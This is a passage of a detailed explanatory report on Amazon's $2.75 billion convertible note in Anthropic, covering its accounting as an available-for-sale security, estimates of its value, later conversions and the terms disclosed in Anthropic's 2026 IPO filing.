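# Amazon's $2.75 billion Anthropic convertible note in its 10-Q for the first quarter of 2024

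## The investment, the two notes and the filing

In its quarterly report for the first quarter of 2024, Amazon disclosed that it had bought a second convertible note from the AI company Anthropic, for $2.75 billion. A convertible note is a loan to a company that can turn into shares in it on agreed terms. Amazon had bought the first note, for $1.25 billion, in the third quarter of 2023. The second purchase brought its investment in Anthropic to $4 billion, the maximum Amazon had announced in September 2023. The disclosure is a few sentences long and appears in the notes to the financial statements.

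Amazon is a US listed company best known for its online stores. Its annual report for 2023, which SEC Info reproduces, lists three segments: North America, International and Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS, the cloud computing business, sells computing power, storage, databases and machine learning tools to other organizations. It has much lower sales than the stores but earns most of the profit. For the first quarter of 2024, Amazon (2024) reported that AWS made $25.0 billion of the company's $143.3 billion in sales and $9.4 billion of its $15.3 billion in operating income.

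Anthropic, PBC, which develops the Claude family of AI models, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In early 2024 it was privately held, so its shares had no daily price set by a stock exchange. It was already both a customer of Amazon and a supplier to it. In the same results release, Amazon listed Anthropic among the customers for AWS's own AI chips and announced that AWS customers could now use the Claude 3 models through Bedrock, AWS's service for using language models from several developers.

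The quarterly report is a Form 10-Q, which US listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after each of the first three quarters of their financial year. After the fourth, they file an annual report, Form 10-K. An outside accountant audits the annual statements but gives the quarterly ones only a lighter check, called a review, so companies label them unaudited. Both forms contain the main financial statements followed by numbered notes, in which the company explains its accounting methods and breaks down some of the totals. A company of Amazon's size has 40 days from the end of the quarter to file, so this report was due by 10 May 2024.

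### Why an investor might want a note

Anyone who buys new shares in a private company has to agree with it on what the whole company is worth at the time. This is difficult when the company is growing fast, and a mistake can be expensive. Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $60 billion, up from $18 billion the year before, according to a January 2025 Wall Street Journal report excerpted by securitiex in *Complex forecast topic*.

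A convertible note is a loan that later turns into shares, so the investor and the company don't have to set a share price when the money is lent. The loan usually converts at the company's next large sale of shares, at a price that depends on what the new investors pay. The Journal reported that a later Amazon note, from November 2024, would become equity at the valuation set in the funding round then under way.

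Putting off the price does not by itself favor the investor, though. In a hypothetical case, someone lends $100 million to a company worth $1 billion, and the next funding round values it at $4 billion. If the lender had bought shares at the start, they would now be worth $400 million. A note that converts at the new price yields only $100 million of shares, so the lender misses the growth in between. Lenders often ask for something in return. One common term is a discount. With 20% off the new price, the $100 million buys shares worth $125 million. Another is a valuation cap, under which the note converts as if the company were worth no more than a fixed sum. With a $2 billion cap, the lender would pay half the new price and receive shares worth $200 million.

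Until a note converts, its holder is also a creditor, and creditors come before shareholders if the company fails, though that protection may not be worth much when the borrower has spent the money on computing and salaries. The holder does not yet own part of the company, which can suit a large firm that wants a close business relationship before it takes a formal stake. GeekWire, covering the conversion of part of Amazon's investment in 2025, wrote that the step was "starting to transform Amazon's investment into a more formal ownership stake". By then Amazon had invested or committed $8 billion, all of it initially through convertible notes, according to GeekWire. These are the usual reasons for choosing a note, and how much each mattered to Amazon is guesswork.

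### From the announcement to the filing

In September 2023, Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic. It bought the first note, for $1.25 billion, before the quarter ended on 30 September. The day after Amazon's results call of 26 October, Wilson (2023) correctly reported in *Amazon talks AI, not grocery, during Q3 call* that the company had invested $1.25 billion so far and that the investment "could grow to as much as $4 billion".

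Amazon had until the end of March 2024 to invest the remaining $2.75 billion, and on 27 March it announced that it was doing so. *Why Amazon's multi-billion dollar AI alliance with Anthropic isn't the game-changer* (Goldman, 2024), published the next day, gives the day of the announcement as Wednesday. Fortune (2024), reporting the same day as the announcement, described the payment as completing the previous year's deal and gave the new total as $4 billion.

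Amazon's first quarter ended on 31 March, so the 10-Q for that quarter was the first periodic report to cover both notes. Amazon published the results in a press release on 30 April and sent the release to the SEC with a Form 8-K, which companies use to report significant events between periodic reports. The SEC's index page for Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2024) shows that the agency accepted it at 16:10 that day, ten minutes after the New York stock market closed.

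The date of the 10-Q is less clear, because secondary sources disagree by a day. Docoh, a filings website, lists it as 30 April, the same date as the 8-K. The stock-trading platform Moomoo's page on the report, *Amazon* (2024), is stamped 06:13 on 1 May, with no time zone. If that is Hong Kong or Singapore time, Amazon submitted the 10-Q at 18:13 on 30 April in New York, which would explain Docoh's date. But the SEC dates periodic reports that arrive after 17:30 Eastern time to the next business day, so the official filing date would still be 1 May. If the stamp is in New York time, the filing date is also 1 May.

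1 May is probably the official date, and 30 April may well be the day Amazon sent the document. The serial numbers fit either date. OpenCapital's number for the 10-Q ends in 83 and the 8-K's ends in 81, which puts the 10-Q shortly after the 8-K in Amazon's sequence. A one-day gap would also match what Amazon did a year later, when, as GeekWire reported, it held its results call on a Thursday and filed the 10-Q on Friday morning.

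### A right or an obligation

In September 2023, Amazon may have agreed to pay another $2.75 billion by the end of March, or it may have secured only the option to do so. Journalists often describe the money in deals like this one as "committed", but that word fits the second note only if Amazon was obliged to pay.

Amazon's 10-K, filed in early February 2024, points toward the second reading but does not settle the matter. It describes an "agreement that expires in Q1 2024 to invest up to an additional" $2.75 billion in a second convertible note. Two parts of that wording do not fit well with a firm duty to pay. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so on its face a smaller note, or none, would have been consistent with the agreement. "Expires" is the normal word for an option or an offer, which lapses if nobody takes it up, whereas a debt does not lapse on the date it falls due.

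Still, "an agreement to invest" can also describe a promise, and Amazon doesn't say who held the choice. Its words would fit just as well if Anthropic could require Amazon to invest, up to a limit and until a deadline. Fortune reports more specifically that under the September deal Amazon "had the right to contribute the additional funds" as a convertible note, if it did so before the end of March. This is a journalist's summary, not the text of the contract, but it agrees with the 10-K on the deadline and the form of the investment, and it explains both of the awkward words. The evidence better supports the view that Amazon had a right, but no duty, to buy the second note.

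Until late March 2024, the $4 billion was a maximum. Amazon had paid $1.25 billion and, if Fortune's account is right, Anthropic could not demand the other $2.75 billion. Saying in January 2024 that Amazon had committed $4 billion would therefore have overstated its commitment. After Amazon bought the $2.75 billion note, the total was right, but "invested" was more exact than "committed". Later coverage tends to combine the two, as when GeekWire gives a single figure for what Amazon has "invested and committed".

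The difference also affects what one can infer from the purchase. If Amazon had been obliged to buy the note, the March payment would show only that it met its obligation. If it was free to decline, the payment is some evidence that six months into the partnership Amazon still thought the note worth buying at the full amount. The strength of that evidence depends on the price. If the two companies had fixed the conversion terms in September 2023 and Anthropic's value had risen since, the note would have been a bargain, and Amazon would have had reason to buy it whatever it thought of the partnership.

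### The passage on Anthropic

Amazon repeated a short passage on Anthropic in successive periodic reports and updated it as the investment grew. In the 10-K for 2023, the passage is in Note 1, in the description of accounting policies for investments. In the 10-Q for the second quarter of 2024, which covers the same two convertible notes as the first-quarter report, it is in Note 2, under non-marketable investments, which are holdings with no ready market. The quotations below are from the 10-K, and the account of how the passage changed once Amazon held both convertible notes is based on the second-quarter 10-Q.

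The 10-K version has five sentences. In the first, Amazon reports that in the third quarter of 2023 it invested in a $1.25 billion note from Anthropic "which is convertible to equity". That sentence gives no other details about conversion.

In the 10-Q, Amazon classifies the note as "available for sale", a category of debt securities that companies carry at fair value. It records unrealized gains and losses in "Accumulated other comprehensive income (loss)", a part of shareholders' equity that is separate from net income. Amazon places the note in Level 3, the tier for fair-value estimates that rely on inputs nobody can observe in a market.

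The fourth is the sentence about the expiring agreement, which changed in substance because Amazon had bought the second note. Instead of an agreement to invest up to $2.75 billion, which might have lapsed on 31 March, Amazon now reports a completed investment of $2.75 billion, made in the first quarter of 2024. The accounting treatment that applied to one note in the 10-K now applies to both.

Amazon also says in the 10-Q that it does business with Anthropic, mainly through AWS, which supplies cloud computing and access to its own chips.

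A few sentences may seem little for a purchase of this size. Amazon's operations generated $19.0 billion of cash in the quarter, according to Moomoo's summary, and the second note cost about a seventh of that. SEC Info's copy of the 10-K gives more detail about Amazon's stake in the electric vehicle maker Rivian, which was worth $3.7 billion at the end of 2023. It lists the number of shares, the percentages of ownership and votes, and the fair value at two year-ends. Rivian is a listed company over which Amazon says it can exercise significant influence, and Amazon had to include summarized financial information about it. For the first Anthropic note, the same section of the 10-K gives the amount invested but no separate fair value.

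## How Amazon classified the notes, and what that meant for reported profit

Amazon classified the Anthropic notes as available for sale (AFS), so they could rise in value for several quarters without adding to its reported profit. The holder of an AFS security first records a gain in other comprehensive income (OCI), which accumulates in shareholders' equity. The gain enters net income, the usual measure of profit, only when the holder realizes it, for instance by selling the security.

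### Why the notes count as debt securities

US companies follow the Accounting Standards Codification, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) maintains. Under the Codification, the holder of a note must first decide whether the note is a security. A guide by the accounting firm PwC reproduces the definition, which requires the instrument to be in bearer or registered form, or at least recorded in the issuer's books. The instrument must also be of a kind that people commonly trade or recognize as a medium for investment, and it must belong to a class or series or be divisible into one. Many ordinary bank loans don't meet this definition, and lenders account for them under separate rules.

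A note negotiated privately between two companies does not obviously pass the test. But the test leaves room for judgment, according to EY's *Certain investments in debt and equity securities* (2026), a guide from another large accounting firm. The test does not depend on a legal analysis, and an instrument can pass despite some restrictions on its transfer. Amazon must have concluded that the notes passed, since the disclosure rules it applied treat AFS as a class of debt securities. The notes more clearly qualify as debt, because a debt security is one that makes its holder a creditor, and the FASB's list of examples includes convertible debt by name.

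When a company buys a debt security, it puts it into one of three classes. Trading securities are mainly those the company plans to sell soon, often within hours or days. Held-to-maturity securities are those it firmly intends and is able to keep until the borrower repays. All others are classified as available for sale (AFS), a slightly misleading name because Amazon did not need any plan to sell the notes.

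Amazon could not realistically have classified the notes as held-to-maturity. A company carries held-to-maturity securities at amortized cost, which is roughly the purchase price adjusted for repayments and any premium or discount. It ignores changes in market value because it expects only to collect what the borrower owes. EY points out that buyers of convertible debt generally accept a lower interest rate in the hope of profiting from the shares, so they can't credibly claim to be indifferent to the shares' value.

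AFS was the default classification, but Amazon could probably have chosen another treatment. A company may classify a security as trading at purchase, even if it plans to keep the security. It can also generally elect the "fair value option" for a debt security. Either choice would have put every quarterly change in the notes' value into Amazon's profit.

### Credit losses and the conversion right

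Each quarter, the holder of an AFS security adjusts it to fair value on the balance sheet. If the value rises, the gain goes to OCI after a deduction for deferred tax, which is tax the company expects to pay later. Any interest goes to net income.

Losses also go to OCI, with one main exception. If fair value falls below amortized cost, the holder must estimate how much of the shortfall reflects money it no longer expects the borrower to pay. That part is a credit loss, and it reduces net income immediately. If a $100 note falls to $70 and the holder attributes $15 of the drop to expected nonpayment, it charges $15 to profit and the other $15 to OCI. Under the rules that EY's *FASB Credit Impairment Standard* describes, the holder records the credit loss as an allowance instead of cutting the asset's carrying value, and it can reverse the allowance if the borrower recovers. A note worth more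 than its holder paid has no shortfall, so the exception does not apply, even if the borrower is losing money.

The conversion right is harder to deal with because the holder must sometimes account for it separately from the loan. The right then counts as a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Its changes in value go through net income every quarter, and only the loan stays in AFS. According to EY, the holder must separate the right if its economic risks are not "clearly and closely related" to those of the loan and it would be a derivative on its own. This test applies to AFS notes, but a company can skip it if changes in the whole note's value already go through net income.

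A right to shares is not closely related to a loan, because a share's price depends on much more than interest rates and the borrower's ability to pay. Under the second part of the test, however, the holder of a private company's note usually does not have to split it. A derivative normally has to allow net settlement, meaning that the parties can settle the difference in value in cash or the holder receives something it can readily turn into cash. Shares in a private company generally cannot readily be turned into cash, although listed shares often can. Other clauses, such as one that pays the holder a fixed value in shares, can lead to a different result, and Amazon has not published the contracts that would show whether its notes include any.

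Later accounts suggest that Amazon did not account for the conversion right separately from the notes. When part of the notes converted in early 2025, Amazon moved a gain of about $3.3 billion, mostly from that conversion, from accumulated OCI into net income, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for that quarter. If Amazon had treated the conversion right as a derivative, much of that gain would presumably have been included in profit earlier.

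### Putting a value on a note that nobody trades

Fair value is the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale between market participants on the reporting date. Companies sort their estimates into three levels by the evidence behind them. A Level 1 estimate is a quoted price for the identical asset in an active market, such as the price of a listed share. A Level 2 estimate uses other observable evidence, such as quoted prices for similar assets, and Amazon puts its corporate bonds there. A Level 3 estimate has to rely on the company's own assumptions about what a buyer would pay.

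The notes are in Level 3 because the least observable input that matters to an estimate determines its level. A new funding round at Anthropic would give Amazon an observable price for one class of shares. To price a note from that, Amazon would still have to judge when the note will convert and on what terms, and how much a buyer would deduct because the note is hard to resell.

In its 2025 report, Amazon says that when valuing the notes it considers the rights attached to them, Anthropic's other securities, recent and expected share offerings, the likely timing and type of any event that would let investors cash out, and a discount for the difficulty of selling. It does not explain how it combines these factors. One simple way is to average the possible outcomes and discount the result.

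A hypothetical note costs $100. The investor sees an 80% chance that in a year it will convert into shares worth $140, and a 20% chance that the company will fail and pay back $40. The weighted average is $120. A buyer who wants a 20% return for the wait, the risk and the difficulty of selling would pay $100. Then a funding round goes well, and the investor expects the shares to be worth $185. The average rises to $156 and the note's value to $130. Someone who put the chance of conversion at 90% would value the note at about $142 after the same round. A professional valuation would include more outcomes and dates, but people could disagree about its assumptions in the same way.

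The price of a new security is usually a good measure of its fair value on the first day. But if Amazon had held a right to buy the second note since September 2023, that right could have become valuable. EY describes a rule for some options to buy debt securities. It applies if the option is not a derivative, requires delivery of the security itself and had no built-in profit when the holder acquired it. If the holder classes the option as AFS, changes in its value go to OCI. On exercise, the holder records the security at the exercise price plus the option's fair value. If this rule applied, Amazon may have first recorded the second note at more than $2.75 billion. The passage on Anthropic does not mention an option value.

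### The details Amazon left out

As PwC notes, AFS securities fall under the disclosure rules for assets that a company regularly measures at fair value. These rules require the most disclosure for Level 3 assets. A listed company has to describe its valuation technique for them and give figures for the important unobservable inputs, such as discount rates. It also has to reconcile the opening and closing balances, showing purchases, sales and gains separately, and explain how uncertain the estimate is. Separate rules for AFS securities require disclosure of amortized cost, total fair value, unrealized gains and losses, and maturities.

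The passage on the notes in Amazon's 10-Q for the first quarter of 2024 does not include a separate fair value, the valuation technique or its inputs, the reconciliation, or the maturity dates.

Amazon gives no reason, but it may have considered the notes immaterial. Companies can omit a required disclosure about an item too small to influence a reasonable investor. The $4 billion that Amazon had paid was less than 2% of its $216.7 billion in shareholders' equity at the end of March 2024, though the notes may already have been worth more than Amazon had paid. The shorter format allowed for quarterly reports is a weaker explanation, because the annual report for 2023 also gave no separate fair value for the first note.

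Amazon's later disclosure fits the materiality explanation. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, when the holding was much larger, Amazon gave an estimated fair value for the notes and described its valuation methods, but the passage had no figures for the inputs and no reconciliation.

### A $100 note from purchase to conversion

In the invented example, the investor buys the note for $100. By the end of the next quarter its fair value is $130, and in the quarter after that it converts into preferred shares worth $130. The example assumes a tax rate of 25%, close to the rate implied by the tax on Amazon's 2025 gain, and no tax bill from the conversion itself.

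| | Purchase | Value rises to $130 | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset on the balance sheet | $100 note | $130 note | $130 of shares |
| Deferred tax liability | $0 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| OCI for the quarter, after tax | $0 | +$22.50 | −$22.50 |
| Net income for the quarter, after tax | $0 | $0 | +$22.50 |
| Accumulated OCI | $0 | $22.50 | $0 |

In the second quarter the investor's shareholders' equity grows by $22.50 after tax, but its net income does not change. On conversion it reports a gain of $30 before tax and $22.50 after, and deducts $22.50 from OCI. Without this deduction, called the reclassification adjustment, the gain would count twice in shareholders' equity. Equity does not change in the quarter of conversion, because the gain only moves from accumulated OCI to retained earnings, the profits the company has kept. The investor also receives no cash on conversion.

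Some investors would not report the gain at that point. EY finds "some diversity in practice" over conversions. Some companies treat the fair value of the new shares as their cost, as in the table and as Amazon did in 2025. Others carry the note's original cost over to the shares, and they report no gain on conversion if the shares have no ready market price and the company uses the cost-based method for private shares. The difference may not last long, because notes often convert during a funding round, and the price in that round can require the investor to write up its shares.

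### Rivian and shares in private companies

Amazon accounts for its stake in Rivian differently. Because Rivian is listed, Amazon carries the shares at their market price and records each change in value directly in net income. In the first quarter of 2024, a fall in the value of listed shares, mainly Rivian's, reduced Amazon's pretax income by $2.1 billion. If the investor in the example treated its note this way, it would report the $22.50 profit in the second quarter and nothing on conversion.

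The FASB lets companies carry many private shares at cost, less any impairment. A company that does so has to watch for orderly transactions in the same shares, or in similar shares of the same issuer. When it finds one at a different price, it adjusts its holding to fair value as of that date and records the change in net income. Deciding whether shares are similar takes judgment. In EY's examples, two classes of preferred stock that differ only in their dividend rates may be similar, while common stock and a preferred class with different rights may not be. One shareholder could therefore report a profit from a funding round while another reports none.

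Amazon uses this method for the nonvoting preferred stock it received when part of the notes converted. If Amazon had bought such stock initially, a funding round at a higher price could have raised its profit that quarter. While it held available-for-sale notes, it would have recorded an increase in their estimated value after the same round in other comprehensive income instead.

### Whether the gains belong in profit

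The best argument for AFS treatment is that Level 3 values are uncertain. In the invented valuation, a modest change in the assumed chance of conversion raised the value from $130 to $142. If such estimates went into net income, a company's own assumptions would move its reported profit every quarter, with no sale to check them against. Another argument applies to ordinary bonds. If the borrower pays in full, changes in the bond's price cancel out by maturity, so an investor who holds it until then never realizes them.

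That second reason does not suit a convertible note very well. In 2016 the FASB decided to end AFS treatment for shares. According to PwC's *New Guidance on Recognition and Measurement to Impact Financial Instruments*, the FASB reasoned that shares have no maturity date, so apart from dividends investors get their money mainly by selling, and changes in the shares' value therefore belong in earnings. An investor who expects a note to convert into shares is in much the same position, although still legally a creditor.

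The main objection to AFS treatment is that gains from several periods can enter net income all at once. In an example from EY, a company buys a debt security for $1,000. It is worth $1,200 at the end of the first year, and the company sells it for $1,500 at the end of the second. Net income includes no gain in the first year and $500 in the second, even though $200 of the gain arose in the first. Net income alone therefore makes the first year look worse than it was and the second look better. A holder that can choose when to convert a note can also influence which quarter's net income includes the gain.

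In the meantime, the gains appear in OCI, which has its own statement next to the income statement. But Amazon reports changes in the value of all its AFS debt on one line, which combines the notes with its corporate and government bonds. Publishing the notes' fair value every quarter would largely answer the objection while still keeping an uncertain estimate out of profit. Amazon did not do this in early 2024, so anyone looking for a gain on the notes had to start from the combined line.

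## What the financial statements show about the notes' value

Amazon gave no fair value for its Anthropic holding in its *10-K Annual Report* for 2023 or in its 10-Q for the second quarter of 2024, and there is no sign that it gave one in between. Any figure for March 2024 is therefore an estimate based on totals that mix the notes with other assets. The best estimate is that the holding gained about $640 million before tax during the quarter, though the gain could be anywhere from $350 million to $810 million. This estimate uses the 2024 figures that Amazon reprinted for comparison in its 10-Q for the first quarter of 2025.

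### What Amazon paid

Amazon's cash flow statement combines acquisitions, non-marketable investments and other items in one line, which shows a net outflow of $3,354 million for the first quarter of 2024. If Amazon paid for the second note in full before the quarter ended, the note accounts for $2,750 million (82%) of that outflow and everything else for $604 million. Over the twelve months to March 2024, when Amazon bought both notes, the same line shows an outflow of $5,680 million, which is large enough to include the full $4 billion.

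These figures are consistent with the price but don't show what the notes were worth afterwards. The balance sheet doesn't help much either, because Amazon includes the notes in "Other assets" with items such as deferred tax, acquired intangibles, and video and music rights. The video and music rights alone came to $17.4 billion at the end of 2023.

### The gain in the first quarter of 2024

Amazon's statement of comprehensive income shows that its available-for-sale (AFS) debt securities added $536 million to other comprehensive income (OCI) in the quarter, after $158 million of tax. The gain before tax was therefore $694 million.

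That gain covers all of Amazon's AFS debt, which is mostly corporate bonds, government securities and money market funds. At the end of 2023 these holdings were worth $70,919 million, $346 million less than their cost of $71,265 million. Shortfalls like this are common after interest rates rise. An old bond that pays 1% is worth less than its face value when new ones pay 5%, but its price rises back toward face value as repayment approaches. Some of the $694 million gain may come from bonds recovering in this way.

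By the end of March 2025 the shortfall had shrunk to $67 million, down $279 million over five quarters, or about $56 million a quarter. If it shrank by that average amount in the first quarter of 2024, the notes account for the remaining $638 million of the gain. The recovery may have been uneven, and the securities table for March 2024 in the original 10-Q would give the actual figure for the quarter.

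The bonds' share of the gain has limits, though. If every bond had returned to its cost within the quarter, the bonds would have contributed $346 million and the notes $348 million. This is very unlikely, because $205 million of the shortfall was on bonds with one to five years left to run, which recover slowly. The bonds may instead have lost value, because market interest rates rose during the quarter. Amazon held $5,760 million of debt securities with more than a year to run. A 2% fall, which is a generous allowance, would have reduced their value by $115 million, and the notes would then have gained about $810 million.

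Amazon may also have held convertible notes from other companies. The accounting policies in its 10-K for 2023 refer to available-for-sale "convertible notes" in the plural, when Amazon had bought only one from Anthropic. Any gain on other companies' notes would reduce the share of the total gain that came from Anthropic's.

It is also unclear which Anthropic note the gain belongs to. Amazon announced the second purchase on 27 March, four days before the quarter ended, so that note had almost no time to rise in value after the purchase. The whole gain may have been on the first note, in which case a $1.25 billion investment rose by about half its cost in three months. Or Amazon's right to buy the second note may itself have become valuable, because the terms dated from September 2023. The gain is 16% of the full $4 billion invested in the two notes.

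On the central estimate, the two notes were worth at least $4.6 billion at the end of March 2024, assuming the first had not lost value during 2023. Any gain on the first note in 2023, which Amazon has not published, would add to this total.

### Beside Amazon's profit and the Rivian loss

Amazon's net income for the quarter was $10,431 million, which excludes the gain on the notes. The estimated after-tax gain was about $490 million, so including it would have raised net income by a little under 5%.

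Amazon reported in its results release that net income included a pretax loss of $2.0 billion on its Rivian shares. The loss was about three times the estimated gain on the notes.

Comprehensive income, which is net income plus other comprehensive income (OCI), was $9,873 million. It was lower than net income despite the gain on the notes, because exchange-rate movements reduced the value of Amazon's foreign operations by $1,096 million. Total OCI was a loss of $558 million, so that figure alone does not show the gain.

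### The conversion in early 2025

In the first quarter of 2025, part of the notes converted into nonvoting preferred stock, and Amazon moved $3,263 million of gains from accumulated other comprehensive income into net income. Amazon attributes the amount "primarily" to Anthropic. After $809 million of tax, the gains added $2,454 million to net income, or about 23 cents of Amazon's $1.59 of diluted earnings per share.

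Amazon's comprehensive income did not change, because the reclassification adjustment took the same amount out of OCI. The second column below removes the transfer.

| First quarter of 2025, after tax, $ millions | As reported | Without the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | 17,127 | 14,673 |
| Other comprehensive income | −880 | 1,574 |
| Comprehensive income | 16,247 | 16,247 |

Net income rose by $6,696 million from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, and the transfer accounts for more than a third of the increase. Most of the transferred gain probably arose during 2024, because in the first quarter of 2025 AFS securities of all kinds gained only $48 million before tax and the total value of the Anthropic holding hardly changed. The conversion brought in no cash, so Amazon subtracts gains of this kind from net income when calculating operating cash flow.

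Amazon does not say how much of the notes converted, but its figures allow an estimate. Its holdings of private-company shares, other than those under the equity method, rose from $989 million to $6.1 billion over the quarter. Upward revaluations account for only $37 million of the rise, and Amazon's cash flow statement shows no large net spending on such investments. The new preferred stock was therefore worth roughly $5.1 billion. Subtracting the $3.3 billion gain gives an original cost of about $1.8 billion, so the converted part had nearly tripled in value.

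### From $13.8 billion to $74.2 billion

In the same 10-Q, Amazon put the fair value of its notes at the end of 2024 at about $13.8 billion. The notes had cost $5.3 billion, which included the $4 billion investment and a third note bought for $1.3 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024. The gain was therefore about $8.5 billion, and less than a tenth of it arose in the first quarter of 2024, based on the estimate above.

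Amazon bought another $1.3 billion of Anthropic's notes in the second quarter of 2025 and planned to buy $1.4 billion more in the fourth, according to a summary of a later 10-Q (Game Industry Library, 2025). These purchases brought its total investment in the notes to $8.0 billion by the end of 2025, half of it under the 2023 agreement.

| Date | Total paid for notes | Notes still held | Preferred stock | Total value |
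|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2024 | $4.0 billion | $4.6 billion or more (estimate) | None | $4.6 billion or more (estimate) |
| 31 December 2024 | $5.3 billion | $13.8 billion | None | $13.8 billion |
| 31 March 2025 | $5.3 billion | $8.7 billion (estimate) | $5.1 billion (estimate) | $13.8 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | $8.0 billion | $45.8 billion | $14.8 billion | $60.6 billion |
| 31 March 2026 | $8.0 billion | $42.2 billion | $32.0 billion | $74.2 billion |

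The last column adds the notes' fair values to the recorded amounts for the preferred stock, which Amazon does not revalue every quarter. The total is a book value, and Amazon might not have been able to sell the holding for that much.

The next big gain in net income probably came from a write-up of the preferred stock. Amazon (2025) reported $9.5 billion of pretax gains from its Anthropic investments for the third quarter of 2025, and no notes converted between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The amounts also fit, since $5.1 billion plus $9.5 billion is close to the $14.8 billion that Amazon recorded for the stock at the end of the year.

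The gain on the notes was far larger, and it stayed out of net income. The notes' unrealized gain grew by some $34 billion in nine months, from roughly $5 billion in March 2025, after the conversion, to $39.5 billion at the end of the year. Over the same period, Amazon's accumulated OCI went from a deficit of $914 million to a surplus of $28.2 billion. Those nine months support the complaint that net income alone gives a poor picture of such an investment much more strongly than early 2024 does, although by this time Amazon was publishing the notes' value.

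In the first quarter of 2026, a second portion of the notes converted, and Amazon moved a $4.5 billion gain from other comprehensive income (OCI) into net income. It also wrote up its preferred stock by $12.3 billion because it had observed a higher price. Together, these gains made up about 42% of its $39.8 billion of pretax income. Only the $12.3 billion increased comprehensive income, because the $4.5 billion had already been counted there when it was recorded in OCI.

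The same quarter shows how much results under the two accounting methods can differ. The write-up raised the preferred stock's value by more than 80% from the end of December, while all of Amazon's AFS securities together gained about $1.2 billion before tax. The stock and the notes are claims on the same company, so a gap this wide probably doesn't reflect a real difference in performance. More likely, Amazon had already raised its estimate of the notes' value in 2025, because its method for the notes takes account of expected share offerings, while the preferred stock could be revalued only after an actual transaction.

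### How much belongs to the original $4 billion

Amazon does not divide the total among the individual notes, but the $13.8 billion reported for the end of 2024 can be roughly divided. Amazon had bought the third note only weeks before, and according to the Wall Street Journal it was to convert at the valuation in the funding round then under way, so it was probably worth about what Amazon had paid. That leaves roughly $12.5 billion for the first two notes, a little over three times their cost. Dividing the total in proportion to cost would give them $10.4 billion, but it would also assign the third note growth from before Amazon owned it.

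The division is much less certain for March 2026. The notes Amazon still held were worth $42.2 billion, including an unrealized gain of $36.3 billion, so they had cost about $5.9 billion and grown to about seven times that. The stock from the first conversion had grown more. If the whole write-up in early 2026 applies to that stock, it was worth about $27 billion, some fifteen times what Amazon had paid for the underlying notes. Those notes probably came from the original $4 billion, because their percentage gain at conversion was close to the estimated gain on the first two notes at the end of 2024. If they did, and the rest of the original investment grew as much as the average remaining note, the $4 billion had become a little over $40 billion. Simply splitting the value in proportion to cost gives $37 billion.

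These estimates will be harder to update because Amazon has since invested much more in Anthropic. It bought $5 billion of nonvoting preferred stock soon after March 2026, and Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026), citing Amazon's 10-Q, gives a total of $10 billion for the second quarter. Amazon has now invested at least $18 billion, and the two notes from 2023 and 2024 make up less than a quarter of that.

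In the third quarter of 2026, the most recent, Amazon's net income fell to $20.7 billion from $21.2 billion a year earlier, even though operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion. Amazon (2026) attributes the fall mainly to the $9.5 billion gain from Anthropic in the earlier quarter. There can't have been a similar gain this time unless large losses elsewhere offset it, because operating income alone, taxed at the 24% rate of early 2026, would leave $21.4 billion, more than the net income Amazon reported. The remaining notes may still have risen in value during the quarter, since an increase would have gone to OCI rather than net income.

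## What the filing disclosed about the terms, and what later documents added

In 2024 Amazon disclosed only the outline of its deal with Anthropic: two notes convertible to equity, their sizes, and a commercial arrangement, primarily for AWS cloud services, that included the use of AWS's own chips.

Amazon did not disclose in the filing the notes' conversion price or any discount, the events that would trigger conversion, the interest rate, or the maturity date. It also did not disclose what share of Anthropic it might receive through the notes, whether it had voting or board rights, or how much Anthropic was spending on AWS.

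Amazon named Anthropic in its filing, which some companies don't do. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings for 2026 and counted eighteen business ties. Both sides named the tie in only four cases, including Amazon's.

Many of the missing terms became public in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic held its initial public offering. The main document is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the SEC before such an offering. Anthropic filed it on 26 October with the share price and the number of shares left blank, and filled in more with later amendments. The SEC declared it effective on 18 November, and Anthropic set the price at $83 a share the same day (Anthropic, 2026). The offering closed on 20 November with 1.127 billion shares sold, including all the extra shares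 that the banks running the sale had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026).

### The conversion price

In its 10-Q for the first quarter of 2025, Amazon reported that part of its notes had converted to nonvoting preferred stock. This was the first new evidence about the terms, and it showed what kind of shares the notes converted into but not the conversion price.

Anthropic published its financing contracts with the S-1 but blacked out several conversion prices, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). SEC rules allow companies to redact information that they treat as confidential and that is not material. On 17 November Anthropic released more of the terms. The notes Amazon bought in 2023 and 2024 convert at roughly $2.09 or $5.05 a share, "depending on the year", according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after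 IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026).

That phrase leaves the conversion price of the March 2024 note unclear. If the year refers to the purchase, the note converts at $5.05. If it refers to the agreement, the note converts at $2.09, because Amazon bought it under the September 2023 deal.

The number of shares suggests that the $2.75 billion note was also convertible at $2.09. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites the final prospectus as showing that the notes Amazon still held had $6.2 billion of principal and could convert into 1.84 billion shares, at an average of about $3.37 each. If only the $1.25 billion note from 2023 had the lower price, the remaining notes would convert into at most 1.58 billion shares. To reach 1.84 billion, about $2.2 billion has to convert at $2.09 and the other $4.0 billion at $5.05. The $4.0 billion matches what Amazon paid for the notes it bought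 from late 2024 onward. The $2.2 billion is close to the roughly $1.9 billion that remained of the original investment after the conversions in 2025 and 2026, if those conversions used only the older notes.

The March 2024 note probably converts at about $2.09 a share, but this is an inference from rounded prices in a news report, and the text of the note could still contradict it. At that price, $2.75 billion converts into 1.3 billion shares, compared with 545 million at $5.05. The difference is worth about $64 billion at the offering price.

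If the first two notes had the same price, that would also suggest that the companies had agreed on the pricing terms in September 2023, so the second note may already have been worth more than Amazon paid when it bought it.

### What triggers conversion

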